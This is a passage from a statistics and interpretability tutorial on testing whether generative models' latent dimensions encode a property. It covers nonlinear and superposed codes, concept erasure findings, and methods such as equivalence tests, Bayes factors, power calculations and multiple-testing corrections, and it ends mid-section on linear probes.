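although raising $z_1$ by one unit with $z_2$ fixed raises $y$ by one unit. Statisticians call this suppression. The direct effect of $z_1$ and its indirect association through $z_2$ cancel. The variance of $y$ is 3 and its correlation with $z_2$ is $-1.5/\sqrt3\approx-0.87$, so $z_2$ alone explains 75% of the variance and adding $z_1$ explains the remaining 25%. If the code is Gaussian, $z_1$ and $y$ are even independent, and no test on $z_1$ alone could find the connection. The means of a VAE's encoder are often correlated, as Locatello and colleagues found,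 so an auditor cannot assume that this never happens.

Suppression cannot hide a linear code from every dimension, because then all the correlations would be zero.

### Codes with no linear trace

A nonlinear code can have zero correlation with every dimension at once. One simple condition is enough. Suppose the codes $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely, as under a standard Gaussian prior, and the property has the same value at both, so that $y=f(z)=f(-z)$. Then

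$$\mathbb{E}[z_jf(z)]=\mathbb{E}[-z_jf(-z)]=-\mathbb{E}[z_jf(z)]$$

and the expectation must be zero. Each dimension has mean zero, so this expectation is its covariance with the property. The condition still holds after any rotation, so no other choice of axes reveals a correlation either. All four codes below meet it, but they differ in what other tests of a single dimension can find.

A property can depend on the product of two latent dimensions and be uncorrelated with each. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard normal variables and $y=z_1z_2$. For any given $z_1$, the average of $y$ is zero, so even a nonlinear curve fitted to $y$ against $z_1$ would be flat. But the spread of $y$ grows with the size of $z_1$, and the correlation between $z_1^2$ and $y^2$ is $2/\sqrt{2\cdot8}=0.5$. This can happen if one dimension rises with solubility in one class of molecules and falls with it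 in another, while a second dimension gives the class. The two trends cancel exactly only if the classes are equally common. With a 60–40 split, if both classes have the same average solubility and $z_1$ determines solubility exactly within each, the correlation is 0.2.

A property can depend on the exclusive-or of two signs. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and each is positive with probability ½, and let $y$ be 1 if they have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Whatever the value of $z_1$, $y$ is 1 with probability ½, and the same holds for $z_2$. Neither dimension alone contains any information about $y$, so no single-dimension test can detect the property. Together the two dimensions determine $y$ exactly, which is 1 bit of information.

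If a property $y$ is the distance from the origin, $y=\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2}$, its correlations with $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both zero, but the correlation between $z_1^2$ and $y^2$ is $2/\sqrt{2\cdot4}\approx0.71$. With $d$ dimensions this falls to $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.06 for 256, so a distance over the whole code is hard to detect even after squaring the dimensions. The badly aligned β-VAEs of Zietlow and colleagues encoded the scene's orientation as a distance over two dimensions.

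Suppose the earlier code for a shape's rotation, $z_1=\cos\theta$ and $z_2=\sin\theta$, describes an ellipse, and the property is how nearly horizontal the ellipse lies. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn, so $\cos2\theta$ is a natural measure of this property. When $\theta$ is uniform, $\cos2\theta$ has zero correlation with each dimension, but $z_1$ determines it exactly, because $\cos2\theta=2z_1^2-1$. The ellipse's slant to the left or right, measured by $\sin2\theta=2z_1z_2$, can only be determined from both dimensions, because $z_1$ alone gives its size but not its sign.

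The choice of property can also hide what a latent dimension encodes. In Vafaii (2023), *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function with Generative Modeling*, a VAE trained on simulated motion had latent dimensions that looked badly entangled because they shared about as much information with one component of the observer's velocity as with the others. When Vafaii described velocity by speed and direction instead, one of them turned out to encode speed alone, and its DCI disentanglement score rose from about 0.38 to 0.81. If all directions of motion are equally likely, speed has zero correlation with every component of velocity, so an auditor who tests only the components could miss a dimension that tracks speed almost perfectly.

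### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

One way to describe these cases is to divide the information about a property between one latent dimension and all the others. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, use four parts: information unique to the dimension, information unique to the rest of the code, redundant information available from either, and synergistic information available only from both together. There is no agreed formula for the parts, but the total and the two separate amounts limit them. In particular, the synergy is at least

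$$I(y;z)-I(y;z_j)-I(y;z_{\text{rest}})$$

For the exclusive-or code this is $1-0-0=1$ bit, so all the information is synergistic.

A linear code can also have synergy. In the earlier example of two factors encoded at 45°, each dimension gave 0.34 bits about a factor and both together gave 1 bit, so at least 0.32 bits are synergistic. Yet a linear regression recovers the factor as well as any method can. An auditor who finds high synergy therefore knows that single dimensions are misleading, but not whether a linear probe would be enough.

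Tokui and Sato also point out that comparing dimensions one by one can make a code look better aligned than it is. In their example, a code contains two copies of the factors, one aligned with the axes and one rotated across many dimensions. Each rotated dimension contains little information about any one factor, so MIG stays high. Their score, UniBound, compares the best dimension with all the others combined, and it would be close to zero here if the second copy is as precise as the first. So even when one axis correlates strongly with a property, the other axes may also contain it.

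### Distributed, compositional and superposed codes

People often call all of these codes distributed. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) separates two meanings of the word, composition and superposition. Olah sets aside a third, in which a code is merely a rotated version of one that nobody would call distributed, and uses examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe (1989), who compared ways that on-or-off neurons could encode coloured shapes.

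Four colours and four shapes make 16 coloured shapes. A *local* code has one neuron for each of them. A *compositional* code has one neuron per colour and one per shape, so a red square turns on two of the eight. A *dense* code gives each coloured shape its own arbitrary on-off pattern across four neurons, which have 16 possible patterns. The table shows what an auditor would find if all 16 coloured shapes were equally common and the four red ones had the dense patterns 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111.

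| Code | Neurons | "Red": best single neuron | "Red": all neurons, linear | "Red square": best single neuron | "Red square": all neurons, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compositional | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Dense | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

The entries are absolute correlations and multiple correlations. In the dense code, every neuron is on for half of the red shapes and half of all shapes, so no linear combination of the neurons correlates with colour, although the four neurons together determine it. The multiple correlation can also understate how easy a property is to read. In the compositional code, a red square is the only input that turns on both the red neuron and the square neuron, so a threshold on their sum identifies it without error.

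As the table shows, the same code can be local for one property and distributed for another, so the terms are best applied to a code and a property together. A code is *distributed* for a property that depends on many latent dimensions at once, and *compositional* for a property that depends on how several encoded parts combine, as "red square" does in the second row. Olah considers compositional codes good for interpretation because one can understand each part separately. An audit of such a code can fail because the auditor tests for the combination instead of the parts.

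The compositional code turns on the same four neurons for a red circle and a blue square as for a blue circle and a red square, so it does not record which colour belongs to which shape. A network has to encode that pairing in some other way. *Relational Composition* (2024) describes mechanisms in which vectors serve as identifiers that link the parts of an object. Such a vector encodes information by reference and may have no meaning of its own, so it need not correlate with any property of the input. If the colour and the shape each have an identifier, they belong together when the two identifiers match, so the pairing depends on both, much as in the exclusive-or example.

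A *superposed* code has more features than dimensions, as do the small networks that Longon and colleagues trained. Its features lie along almost perpendicular directions, according to *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, which attributes the idea to Anthropic's work on toy models. The features must be sparse, meaning that few are active at a time. Olah explains why by counting what a network can encode with $m$ on-off neurons. It can encode about $m$ features if they combine freely, or exponentially many items if only one occurs at a time, though recovering those items requires a nonlinear step. Sparse features fall between these extremes, because the combinations that never occur leave room for more features.

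Superposition lowers correlations further than spreading does. Suppose a code with 256 dimensions encodes 1,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance by summing one random direction per active feature. Linear regressions on the whole code explain on average only 256/1,000, or 26%, of a feature's variance, because the $R^2$ values of all the features add up to the number of dimensions. A typical single-dimension correlation is $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.03$. If only a few features are active in each example, a nonlinear method may still identify the active features almost perfectly.

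### Hidden codes in trained networks

Research on concept erasure, which tries to remove a property such as gender from a network's codes, provides some evidence that nonlinear traces are common. LEACE, a method Belrose and colleagues built on their theorem, changes the codes as little as possible while making every covariance with the property zero. But Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that nonlinear probes can still recover the property after linear erasure. Hiding it from every probe requires the whole code to be statistically independent of the property, a much stronger condition than zero covariance.

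*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) gives an idea of how much remains after linear erasure. It used codes that the language model BERT computed from short biographies, from which a nonlinear probe identified the person's gender 99.4% of the time. Linear erasure of a two-valued property removes a single dimension. To bring the probe down to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, the researchers also cut the code to 150 dimensions, and accuracy in predicting the person's occupation fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. In these experiments, though, the linear trace was removed on purpose. The results show that a code can contain a property in both linear and nonlinear form, but they are little evidence of how often training produces the nonlinear form alone.

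A nonlinear probe can also fail when the code does contain the property. In Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, small neural networks could not predict an attribute better than chance from an edited code, while a support vector machine, another type of classifier, was right about 80% of the time. The neural networks did about as well after a further step reduced the number of dimensions, so the edited code had already contained the information in a form that was hard for them to learn.

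Sometimes the information does seem to be lost. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested whether CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, keeps a caption's spatial relations in its code for the whole text. A nonlinear probe found more than a linear one in the early layers, but this advantage was gone by the tenth layer. Neither probe did as well at any layer as a linear probe given only a list of the caption's words. The paper concludes that the model loses the relations rather than encoding them nonlinearly. Low correlations therefore justify testing for a hidden code, but not assuming that one exists.

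### A hierarchical and an ordinary VAE

A clear published example of a spread-out code in a generative model comes from two VAEs with 420 latent dimensions each. Vafaii, Yates and Butts (2023), in *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing*, trained them on simulated optic flow, the pattern of motion that a moving observer sees. Eleven factors determine each example: two for the point where the observer is looking, three for the observer's velocity, and six for the position and velocity of a moving object. The hierarchical VAE has 21 groups of 20 latent dimensions, at three spatial scales, and the distribution of each group depends on the groups before it. The ordinary VAE has a single group. Both have about 24 million parameters.

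| Measure | Hierarchical VAE | Ordinary VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Best single correlation, horizontal gaze position | −0.91 | 0.34 |
| Best single correlation, vertical gaze position | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| $R^2$ of a linear regression on the whole code, average of 11 factors | 0.898 | 0.548 |

The regression suggests that the ordinary VAE learned gaze position better than its single dimensions indicate, the best of which explain just 12% and 14% of the variance. The regression's average of 0.548 over 11 factors gives a total of 6.0. Vafaii and colleagues report that the ordinary VAE failed to capture the object, so the other five factors must account for most of this total. If the six object factors averaged 0.3, for instance, the other five would average 0.85. If the dimensions were also uncorrelated, at least eight of them would have to contribute to horizontal gaze position for it to reach that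 average, because $0.85/0.34^2\approx7.4$. This agrees with the finding that many of the ordinary VAE's latent dimensions helped predict each factor.

The code is still far from an even spread over 420 dimensions, which would give correlations of about 0.04. For the object factors, however, correlations with single dimensions were low and linear recovery from the whole code was also poor. Pictures generated by the ordinary VAE also lacked the object, so the model probably had not learned the property well, and a nonlinear code is a less likely explanation.

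The high score required both the hierarchy and the VAE objective. When Vafaii and colleagues trained both architectures as plain autoencoders, without the KL term, the average $R^2$ was 0.456 for the hierarchical one and 0.477 for the non-hierarchical one. They also chose β separately for each VAE to maximise linear recovery, so the ordinary VAE's 0.548 is its best score among the values they tried, from 0.01 to 10.

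## Testing latent dimensions one at a time

Correlating each latent dimension with the property is still a sensible first test, because it takes little compute and usually reveals an axis-aligned property immediately. A null result is harder to interpret because it rules out only some claims about the dimension. In *MolPAQ*, Naqvi and Peng (2026) varied one latent dimension of a molecule generator and scored the drug-likeness of the 669 valid molecules it produced. The Spearman correlation between the dimension and the score was −0.052 (p = 0.18).

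### State the claim and the smallest correlation that matters

An auditor might ask whether the dimension carries the property, or whether it is related to the property at all. If one dimension carries a property and the relationship is roughly linear, the correlation should be large. The auditor could set the minimum at 0.5, where the dimension accounts for 25% of the variance in the property. A study with about 29 examples has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. Naqvi and Peng had 669, so their result easily rules out a correlation of 0.5.

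Showing that the dimension has nothing to do with the property takes far more data. If a code for the property is spread evenly over 256 dimensions and predicts it well as a whole ($R=0.9$), each dimension has a correlation of about 0.056 with the property. An auditor who wants to rule out such a code has to rule out correlations as small as 0.056.

The auditor should write down the claim, the threshold and how the property will be measured before computing any correlations, because anyone who has seen the data can pick a threshold that gives the answer they want. The right threshold depends on the field and on what people will do with the result, so there is no universal rule for it (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, 2026). Researchers often don't state a threshold. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues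 (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result, and none stated the smallest effect of interest.

### Choose where the codes come from

An auditor can encode real examples, decode codes drawn from the prior, or vary one dimension while keeping the others fixed. The correlation between a dimension and a property can differ greatly across these samples, even with the same decoder.

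Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ both have variance 1, have a correlation of 0.5 in the encoded data, and are independent under the prior. The table gives the correlation of $z_1$ with a property that depends mostly on $z_2$ and with the property from the earlier example of suppression.

| Property | Encoded data | Draws from the prior | Traversal of $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y=0.1z_1+z_2$ | 0.57 | 0.10 | 1 |
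| $y=z_1-2z_2$ | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |

With encoded data, the correlation includes the effects of other dimensions that correlate with $z_1$. The 0.57 comes almost entirely from $z_2$. Sampling from the prior removes this overlap, so the correlation reflects how much of the property's variation $z_1$ itself produces. In a traversal, only $z_1$ varies, so the correlation is 1 however small the effect. The change in the property per unit of $z_1$ is a better measure.

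A p-value from a single traversal means little, because one can double the number of examples by halving the step size. A better design starts from many random codes, estimates one slope for each, and treats the starting codes as the sample. The slopes may also differ between starting codes. If $y=z_1z_2$, the slope along $z_1$ equals the value of $z_2$ at the starting code, so it can be positive, negative or zero.

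The correlation also depends on the range of the traversal. If $z_2$ is random and $z_1$ runs evenly from −3 to 3, the correlation for the property in the first row is 0.17 instead of 0.10, because $z_1$ now has a variance of 3. This range also includes many codes that the prior rarely produces.

Encoded data are better for testing claims about what the model has learned from real examples, and draws from the prior are better for testing claims about what it generates. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, found that a VAE does not necessarily encode its own typical outputs consistently. An auditor who decodes draws from the prior should therefore correlate the property with those draws, not with codes obtained by re-encoding the outputs.

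### Rule out an empty null

A correlation can be close to zero for reasons that say little about how the model encodes the property.

The dimension may be passive, meaning the decoder ignores it. Thresholds for this vary widely. *On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder* (2019) counts a dimension as active if the variance of its means is above 0.01, while Rolínek and colleagues required a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a variance of 0.25. *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) instead uses the entropy of the means, a measure of how spread out their values are. Entropy needs no assumption about the prior, so it also works for autoencoders without one. In the paper's β-VAEs, a few dimensions had high entropy and the rest clustered near the bottom, so the exact threshold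 matters less.

Some dimensions are mixed, meaning they are active for some inputs and passive for others. If a dimension is active for 20% of the examples and has a correlation of 0.8 with the property among those, its correlation over all examples is about 0.36. Mixed dimensions can be distinguished from active ones by the encoder's noise variance, which in a mixed dimension is close to 0 for some examples and close to 1 for others. Clapham and colleagues note that the entropy of the means does not reliably distinguish the two.

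The property may hardly vary in the sample. When Naqvi and Peng asked their generator for molecules with different values of logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, the median logP of the molecules it produced stayed between about 3.0 and 3.4. A narrow range weakens the correlation because rounding and measurement error make up more of the variation. If nothing else affected the measurement, the narrow range would do no harm, since correlation does not depend on scale. Selecting examples by the property has a similar effect. If the correlation is 0.5 in the full data and the selected examples have only 30% of the property's usual standard deviation, the correlation drops to 0.17.

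Dropping invalid outputs can remove a correlation between a latent dimension and a property. Given random codes, Naqvi and Peng's generator produced valid molecules 78.7% of the time. Suppose the dimension and the property are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.27, and outputs are invalid when the sum of their two standardised values is high. Discarding the 21.3% with the highest sums then brings the correlation to zero. Auditors should therefore report how many outputs they dropped and test whether validity itself varies along the dimension.

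Post-processing can hide a latent dimension's effect on a property. The last stage of the same generator builds two candidate molecules and returns the one with the better score. The score is higher for drug-like molecules and lower for those that are hard to synthesise or have a high logP. If one candidate's score rises with $z_j$ and the other's falls at the same rate, the better score depends only on the absolute value of $z_j$. Its correlation with $z_j$ is then zero if positive and negative values of $z_j$ are equally common. Measuring the property before and after this selection would reveal the problem.

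With encoded data, the auditor also has to choose between the encoder's means and the sampled codes. The encoder's noise is independent of the property, so it lowers the correlation:

$$r_{\text{sampled}}=r_{\text{mean}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_j)+\overline{\sigma_j^2}}}$$

where $\overline{\sigma_j^2}$ is the average noise variance. For an active dimension with a noise variance of 0.05 and means with variance 0.95, the factor is 0.97. For a passive dimension whose means have a standard deviation of 0.01, it is 0.01, which turns a correlation of 0.5 into 0.005. The means show what the encoder extracts, while the sampled codes show what reaches the decoder.

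Passive dimensions can still contain a little information. Clapham and colleagues trained classifiers on the means and found that adding passive dimensions slightly improved accuracy once every dimension had the same scale. Without this rescaling, the values in the passive dimensions were too small to affect accuracy.

### Choose a statistic

Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line fits. It misses symmetric U-shapes, and a few extreme values can dominate it. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on the ranks of the values. It works for any relationship that steadily rises or falls, however curved, and is less sensitive to outliers. It also misses U-shapes.

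Mutual information and distance correlation are zero only if the two variables are independent. Székely and colleagues introduced distance correlation in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2007). For one latent dimension and one property, the calculation is as follows:

1. For every pair of examples $k$ and $l$, compute the distances $a_{kl}=|z_k-z_l|$ and $b_{kl}=|y_k-y_l|$.
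2. From each distance, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the overall mean. This gives $A_{kl}$ and $B_{kl}$.
3. Combine them as in an ordinary correlation:

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2=\frac{\sum_{k,l}A_{kl}B_{kl}}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l}A_{kl}^2\,\sum_{k,l}B_{kl}^2}}$$

Distance correlation is high when examples with similar latent values also have similar property values. A U-shaped relationship meets this condition, even though its two arms cancel in Pearson's correlation. *Brownian distance covariance* (2010) reports simulations in which a distance-based test had more power against non-monotone relationships than the parametric and rank-based tests it was compared with.

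| Statistic | What it misses even with unlimited data | Main practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Symmetric curves; products of two independent dimensions | Outliers |
| Spearman | The same | Needs about 10% more data than Pearson for a weak linear relationship between normal variables |
| Mutual information | Properties that only several dimensions together reveal, as in the exclusive-or code | Estimates are too high and depend on the method |
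| Distance correlation | The same as mutual information | Estimates are too high; less power than Pearson for linear relationships |

Sample estimates of mutual information and distance correlation are usually above zero even for independent variables. With 669 examples, two independent normal variables have an estimated distance correlation of about 0.07. Sorting the same variables into 20 bins each, as Locatello and colleagues did for MIG, gives an estimated mutual information of about 0.4 bits. That error is far larger than the mutual information from a real correlation of 0.11 between normal variables, which is less than 0.01 bits.

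Comparing the estimate with estimates from shuffled data solves much of this problem. One shuffles the property values many times, recomputes the statistic each time, and counts how often it is at least as high as the original. The size of a mutual information estimate is still hard to interpret. Clapham and colleagues, who compared several entropy estimators on latent dimensions, rely only on an estimator's ranking of the dimensions.

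Spearman's correlation is a reasonable main statistic for most audits because it has a sign and a simple confidence interval. Distance correlation is a useful second test for curved relationships. Using both doubles the number of tests, so the corrections below need to account for both.

### Calculate the interval and the sample size

The usual interval for a correlation uses Fisher's transformation, which Shieh (2021), in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, gives as

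$$\hat\zeta=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The transformed correlation $\hat\zeta$ is approximately normal. For $r=-0.052$ and $n=669$, $\hat\zeta$ is also −0.052 to three decimals, with a standard error of 0.0387. The 95% interval is $-0.052\pm1.96\times0.0387$, or −0.127 to 0.024 when converted back to correlations. The formula assumes normal variables and Pearson's correlation, but the standard error is almost the same for a Spearman correlation this close to zero.

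To detect a correlation $\rho$ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, one needs about

$$n=3+\left(\frac{1.960+0.842}{\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}\right)^2$$

examples. Solving this for $\rho$ with $n=669$ gives 0.11, so Naqvi and Peng's sample was large enough to find correlations of that size or more. To detect 0.056, one needs about 2,500 examples.

Testing many dimensions requires a stricter significance level for each test. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives about 0.02% for 256 dimensions. This raises the critical value in the formula from 1.960 to 3.725.

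| Correlation to detect | Examples for one test | Examples with a Bonferroni correction over 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 190 | 510 |
| 0.1 | 780 | 2,100 |
| 0.056 | 2,500 | 6,600 |

Many generators can produce samples in these numbers. Naqvi and Peng report that generating a molecule from the requested properties takes about 0.065 seconds. At that speed, 6,600 valid molecules would take less than ten minutes, even if a fifth of the outputs were invalid. Encoded data may be harder to get, especially if people have to label the property by hand.

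### Plant an association of known size

The power calculation assumes that every step between the latent code and the recorded property works as intended. To test this with a positive control, the auditor plants an association of known size and checks whether the audit finds it.

The simplest version replaces the real property with an artificial one,

$$y'=\rho\,\tilde z_j+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$$

where $\tilde z_j$ is the latent dimension scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and $e$ is independent noise, also with variance 1. With $\rho=0.11$ and 669 examples, a test of Pearson's correlation should be significant in about 80% of repetitions. In 200 repetitions, that means about 160, give or take 11. If both variables are normal, Spearman's correlation averages 0.105 instead of 0.11, so its power is slightly lower. Shuffling the property should give a significant result only 5% of the time.

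An artificial property tests only the statistics. To test the whole process, the auditor has to change the outputs. For pictures, the auditor can brighten each decoded picture slightly in proportion to $z_j$ and then measure brightness in the usual way. For molecules, the auditor can replace each decoded molecule with one from a library, chosen so that the property has the planned correlation with the dimension. The auditor should make these changes before any filtering or post-processing.

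The planted correlation also helps to interpret the real one. If the auditor plants a correlation of 0.30 and measures 0.15, the process roughly halves correlations, so an interval that extends to 0.10 may be compatible with a true correlation of 0.20. A random-network baseline instead shows how much association can arise without training.

### Why a high p-value is not evidence of no effect

If the true correlation is 0.056, a single test on 669 examples misses it about 70% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore only weak evidence against the association, because it is likely whether or not the association exists.

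Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial with the same problem. It compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. If the treatments had differed by the amount that mattered, the trial would have had only a 5% chance of a significant result. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

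Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant effect, but together all 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

In the molecule example, a small correlation fits the data better than none. By Fisher's approximation, a sample correlation of −0.052 is about 2.5 times as likely if the true value is −0.056 as if it is zero. This is weak evidence, and the ratio is close to its maximum because −0.056 is so near the observed value. Still, the p-value of 0.18 is not evidence that the correlation is zero.

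The mistake is common. Murphy and colleagues estimate that 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discussed a non-significant result treated it as a sign of no effect. Only 4% to 8% explicitly said that the effect might exist but the study had failed to find it.

### An equivalence test

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the correlation is large enough to matter, and the test checks whether the data contradict this. Tomek and colleagues recommend the method of two one-sided tests. With a threshold of 0.10, one test is against correlations of 0.10 or more, and the other is against correlations of −0.10 or less. If both are significant at the 5% level, the correlation is too small to matter. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10.

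For the molecule example, the 90% interval runs from −0.115 to 0.012. The test against 0.10 gives a p-value of about 0.00004, but the test against −0.10 gives 0.11. The result is therefore inconclusive, because the data show neither that there is a correlation nor that it is smaller than 0.10 in size. With a threshold of 0.15, the same data would pass, and the larger of the two p-values would be 0.005, so the auditor has to fix the threshold in advance.

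Equivalence tests need large samples. Even if the true correlation were zero, a test with 669 examples would establish equivalence within ±0.10 only about two-thirds of the time. Shieh calculates that 80% power requires 854 examples if the true correlation is zero, and 2,448 if it is 0.05, because the true value is then closer to the threshold. By the same approximation, showing that a correlation lies within ±0.056 requires about 2,700 examples when the true value is zero.

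With fewer than 272 examples, the two one-sided tests can never establish equivalence within ±0.10, even when the sample correlation is zero. Shieh proposes a more powerful test that can. With 100 examples, a sample correlation within about ±0.010 is enough to pass. But the 90% interval would still extend to about ±0.17, beyond the ±0.10 threshold, so the two one-sided tests seem safer for an audit. With 500 examples, the two methods have almost the same power.

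The test also works for Spearman correlations that are not close to zero, but it then needs a different standard error. *Thermal Perceptual Thresholds are typical in Autism Spectrum Disorder* does this with a threshold of 0.30 and estimates power by simulation. Power was 95% for all 142 participants but 47% for the adults alone, so a threshold that suits a full sample may give too little power in a subgroup.

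*Detecting practically significant dependencies in metric spaces via distance correlations* (2024) proposes a test of whether distance correlation exceeds a chosen threshold. The test can show that a dependence is large enough to matter, but it is not an equivalence test, because its null hypothesis is that the dependence is small. A non-significant result therefore still does not establish that the dependence is small.

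### A Bayes factor

A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Here the null hypothesis is that the correlation is exactly zero. The alternative needs a probability distribution over the possible correlations. Kucharský, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2026), in *Analytic posterior distribution and bayes factor for pearson partial correlations*, give a formula that for an ordinary correlation becomes

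$$\mathrm{BF}_{10}=\frac{\mathrm{B}\left(\tfrac12,\,\alpha+\tfrac{n-1}{2}\right)}{\mathrm{B}\left(\tfrac12,\,\alpha\right)}\;{}_2F_1\!\left(\tfrac{n-1}{2},\tfrac{n-1}{2};\,\alpha+\tfrac n2;\,r^2\right)$$

where $\mathrm B$ is the beta function and ${}_2F_1$ the hypergeometric function, both available in standard software. Values above 1 favour the alternative, and $1/\mathrm{BF}_{10}$ gives the evidence for the null. The number $\alpha$ controls how closely the alternative concentrates around zero. With $\alpha=1$, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. In general, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{2\alpha+1}$.

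The molecule example gives a Bayes factor of 8.4 in favour of zero with $\alpha=1$, but 1.3 with $\alpha=49.5$, which makes the standard deviation 0.1. Under the labels in *A default Bayesian hypothesis test for correlations and partial correlations* (Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2012), the same data are "substantial" evidence for the null in the first case and "anecdotal" in the second. As with the interval, the calculation treats the Spearman correlation as if it were a Pearson correlation.

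The two results differ because they compare zero with different alternatives. With $\alpha=1$, the alternative puts half its probability on correlations above 0.5 in absolute value, which the data clearly exclude. Most of the 8.4 is therefore evidence against large correlations. Wetzels and Wagenmakers show that in a related test, a vague enough alternative can make the support for the null arbitrarily large. For a distributed code, an alternative concentrated on small correlations is more realistic.

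Evidence for zero then builds up slowly, because both hypotheses predict similar data. With $\alpha=49.5$, even a sample correlation of exactly zero in 669 examples would give a Bayes factor of only 2.8, and reaching 10 would take about 9,750 examples. *Bayes factor functions for testing partial correlation coefficients* (2025) makes the same criticism of this family of alternatives, which peak at the null value.

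Non-significant results can differ greatly in how strongly they support no effect. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* reanalyzed 43 such results from a leading medical journal. The evidence for no effect was strong on average but highly variable, and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence.

In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) recommends equivalence tests or intervals for claims that there is no meaningful effect, and Bayes factors or likelihood ratios for claims that there is no effect at all. An equivalence test is usually the better choice for an audit, because most audits concern meaningful effects and a correlation of exactly zero is rarely plausible in a trained network. A Bayes factor is preferable when there is a reason to expect exactly zero, such as when the decoder ignores the dimension. The auditor can also check a Bayes factor as the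 data come in and stop when the evidence is strong enough, which an ordinary p-value does not allow. An auditor who uses a Bayes factor should report it for several values of $\alpha$.

### One chosen dimension or all of them

Naqvi and Peng's result concerns a single dimension, so it is weak evidence about whether another dimension carries the property. Suppose there is a 50% chance that exactly one of ten dimensions carries a property and a 50% chance that none does. An auditor tests one dimension at random and finds nothing. Even if the test never misses, the chance that some dimension carries the property falls only to 47%, because nine candidates remain. If the auditor tests all ten and finds nothing, the chance falls to zero.

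A test of one dimension is more informative if the auditor has a good reason for choosing that dimension, such as a high correlation with the property in separate data.

Testing every dimension creates the opposite problem, which is that some correlations will appear by chance. If 256 dimensions are all unrelated to the property, about 13 will still be significant at the 5% level. With 669 examples, the strongest of the 256 sample correlations will have an average absolute value of about 0.12. A correlation of that size has a p-value of about 0.002 for a dimension chosen in advance, but it is unremarkable as the strongest of 256.

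The Bonferroni correction deals with this by requiring a sample correlation of at least 0.143 at that sample size. Holm's method gives the same protection and sometimes detects more correlations. If the auditor only wants candidates for further study, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is more suitable because it limits the expected share of false findings among them. With all three methods, the auditor has to count every test, so 256 dimensions and three properties make 768 tests. A test based on shuffling needs at least 5,119 shuffles to reach the Bonferroni level with 256 tests. The strongest correlation in a sweep tends to be an overestimate, so the auditor should measure it again on new examples.

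Correcting for multiple tests also makes real associations easier to miss. With 669 examples, the power to detect a true correlation of 0.056 in a given dimension drops from 30% to about 1%. A corrected sweep with no significant results is therefore poor evidence that a particular dimension is unrelated to the property.

To claim that no dimension has a correlation of 0.10 or more in absolute value, the auditor has to establish equivalence for every dimension. Each test can stay at the 5% level, because the overall claim can be wrong only if a dimension with too large a correlation passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, the auditor needs more data for all the dimensions to pass. If all 256 are independent and unrelated to the property, the auditor needs about 2,460 examples for an 80% chance that they all pass, compared with 854 for one dimension.

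A sweep can also reveal a pattern that no individual test establishes. Suppose a property is spread evenly over 256 uncorrelated dimensions, each with a correlation of 0.056. With 669 examples, about 78 of the uncorrected tests will be significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The auditor could not tell which of the 78 were genuine, but the total would be strong evidence that the code contains the property.

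## Testing all latent dimensions together

Testing latent dimensions one at a time can show that the code contains information about a property, but not how well the whole code predicts it. A probe fitted to all the dimensions at once measures this directly, whether or not the property aligns with an axis. But such a probe can also score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned.

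### Fit a linear probe to the whole code

The usual linear probe is ridge regression, which chooses weights $w$ and an intercept $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i\left(y_i-w^\top z_i-b\right)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

The penalty keeps the weights small, which helps when there are few examples per dimension. The auditor removes passive dimensions, chooses $\lambda$ on a validation set and reports $R^2$ on examples not used in the fitting.

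The held-out examples are essential. Suppose an auditor has 669 examples of a code with 256 independent, normally distributed dimensions, and uses five-fold cross-validation, so each probe trains on about 535 examples. Without a penalty, a probe for an unrelated property would still explain about 48% of the variance in its training examples. On new examples, its $R^2$ would be about −0.9, much worse than guessing the mean.

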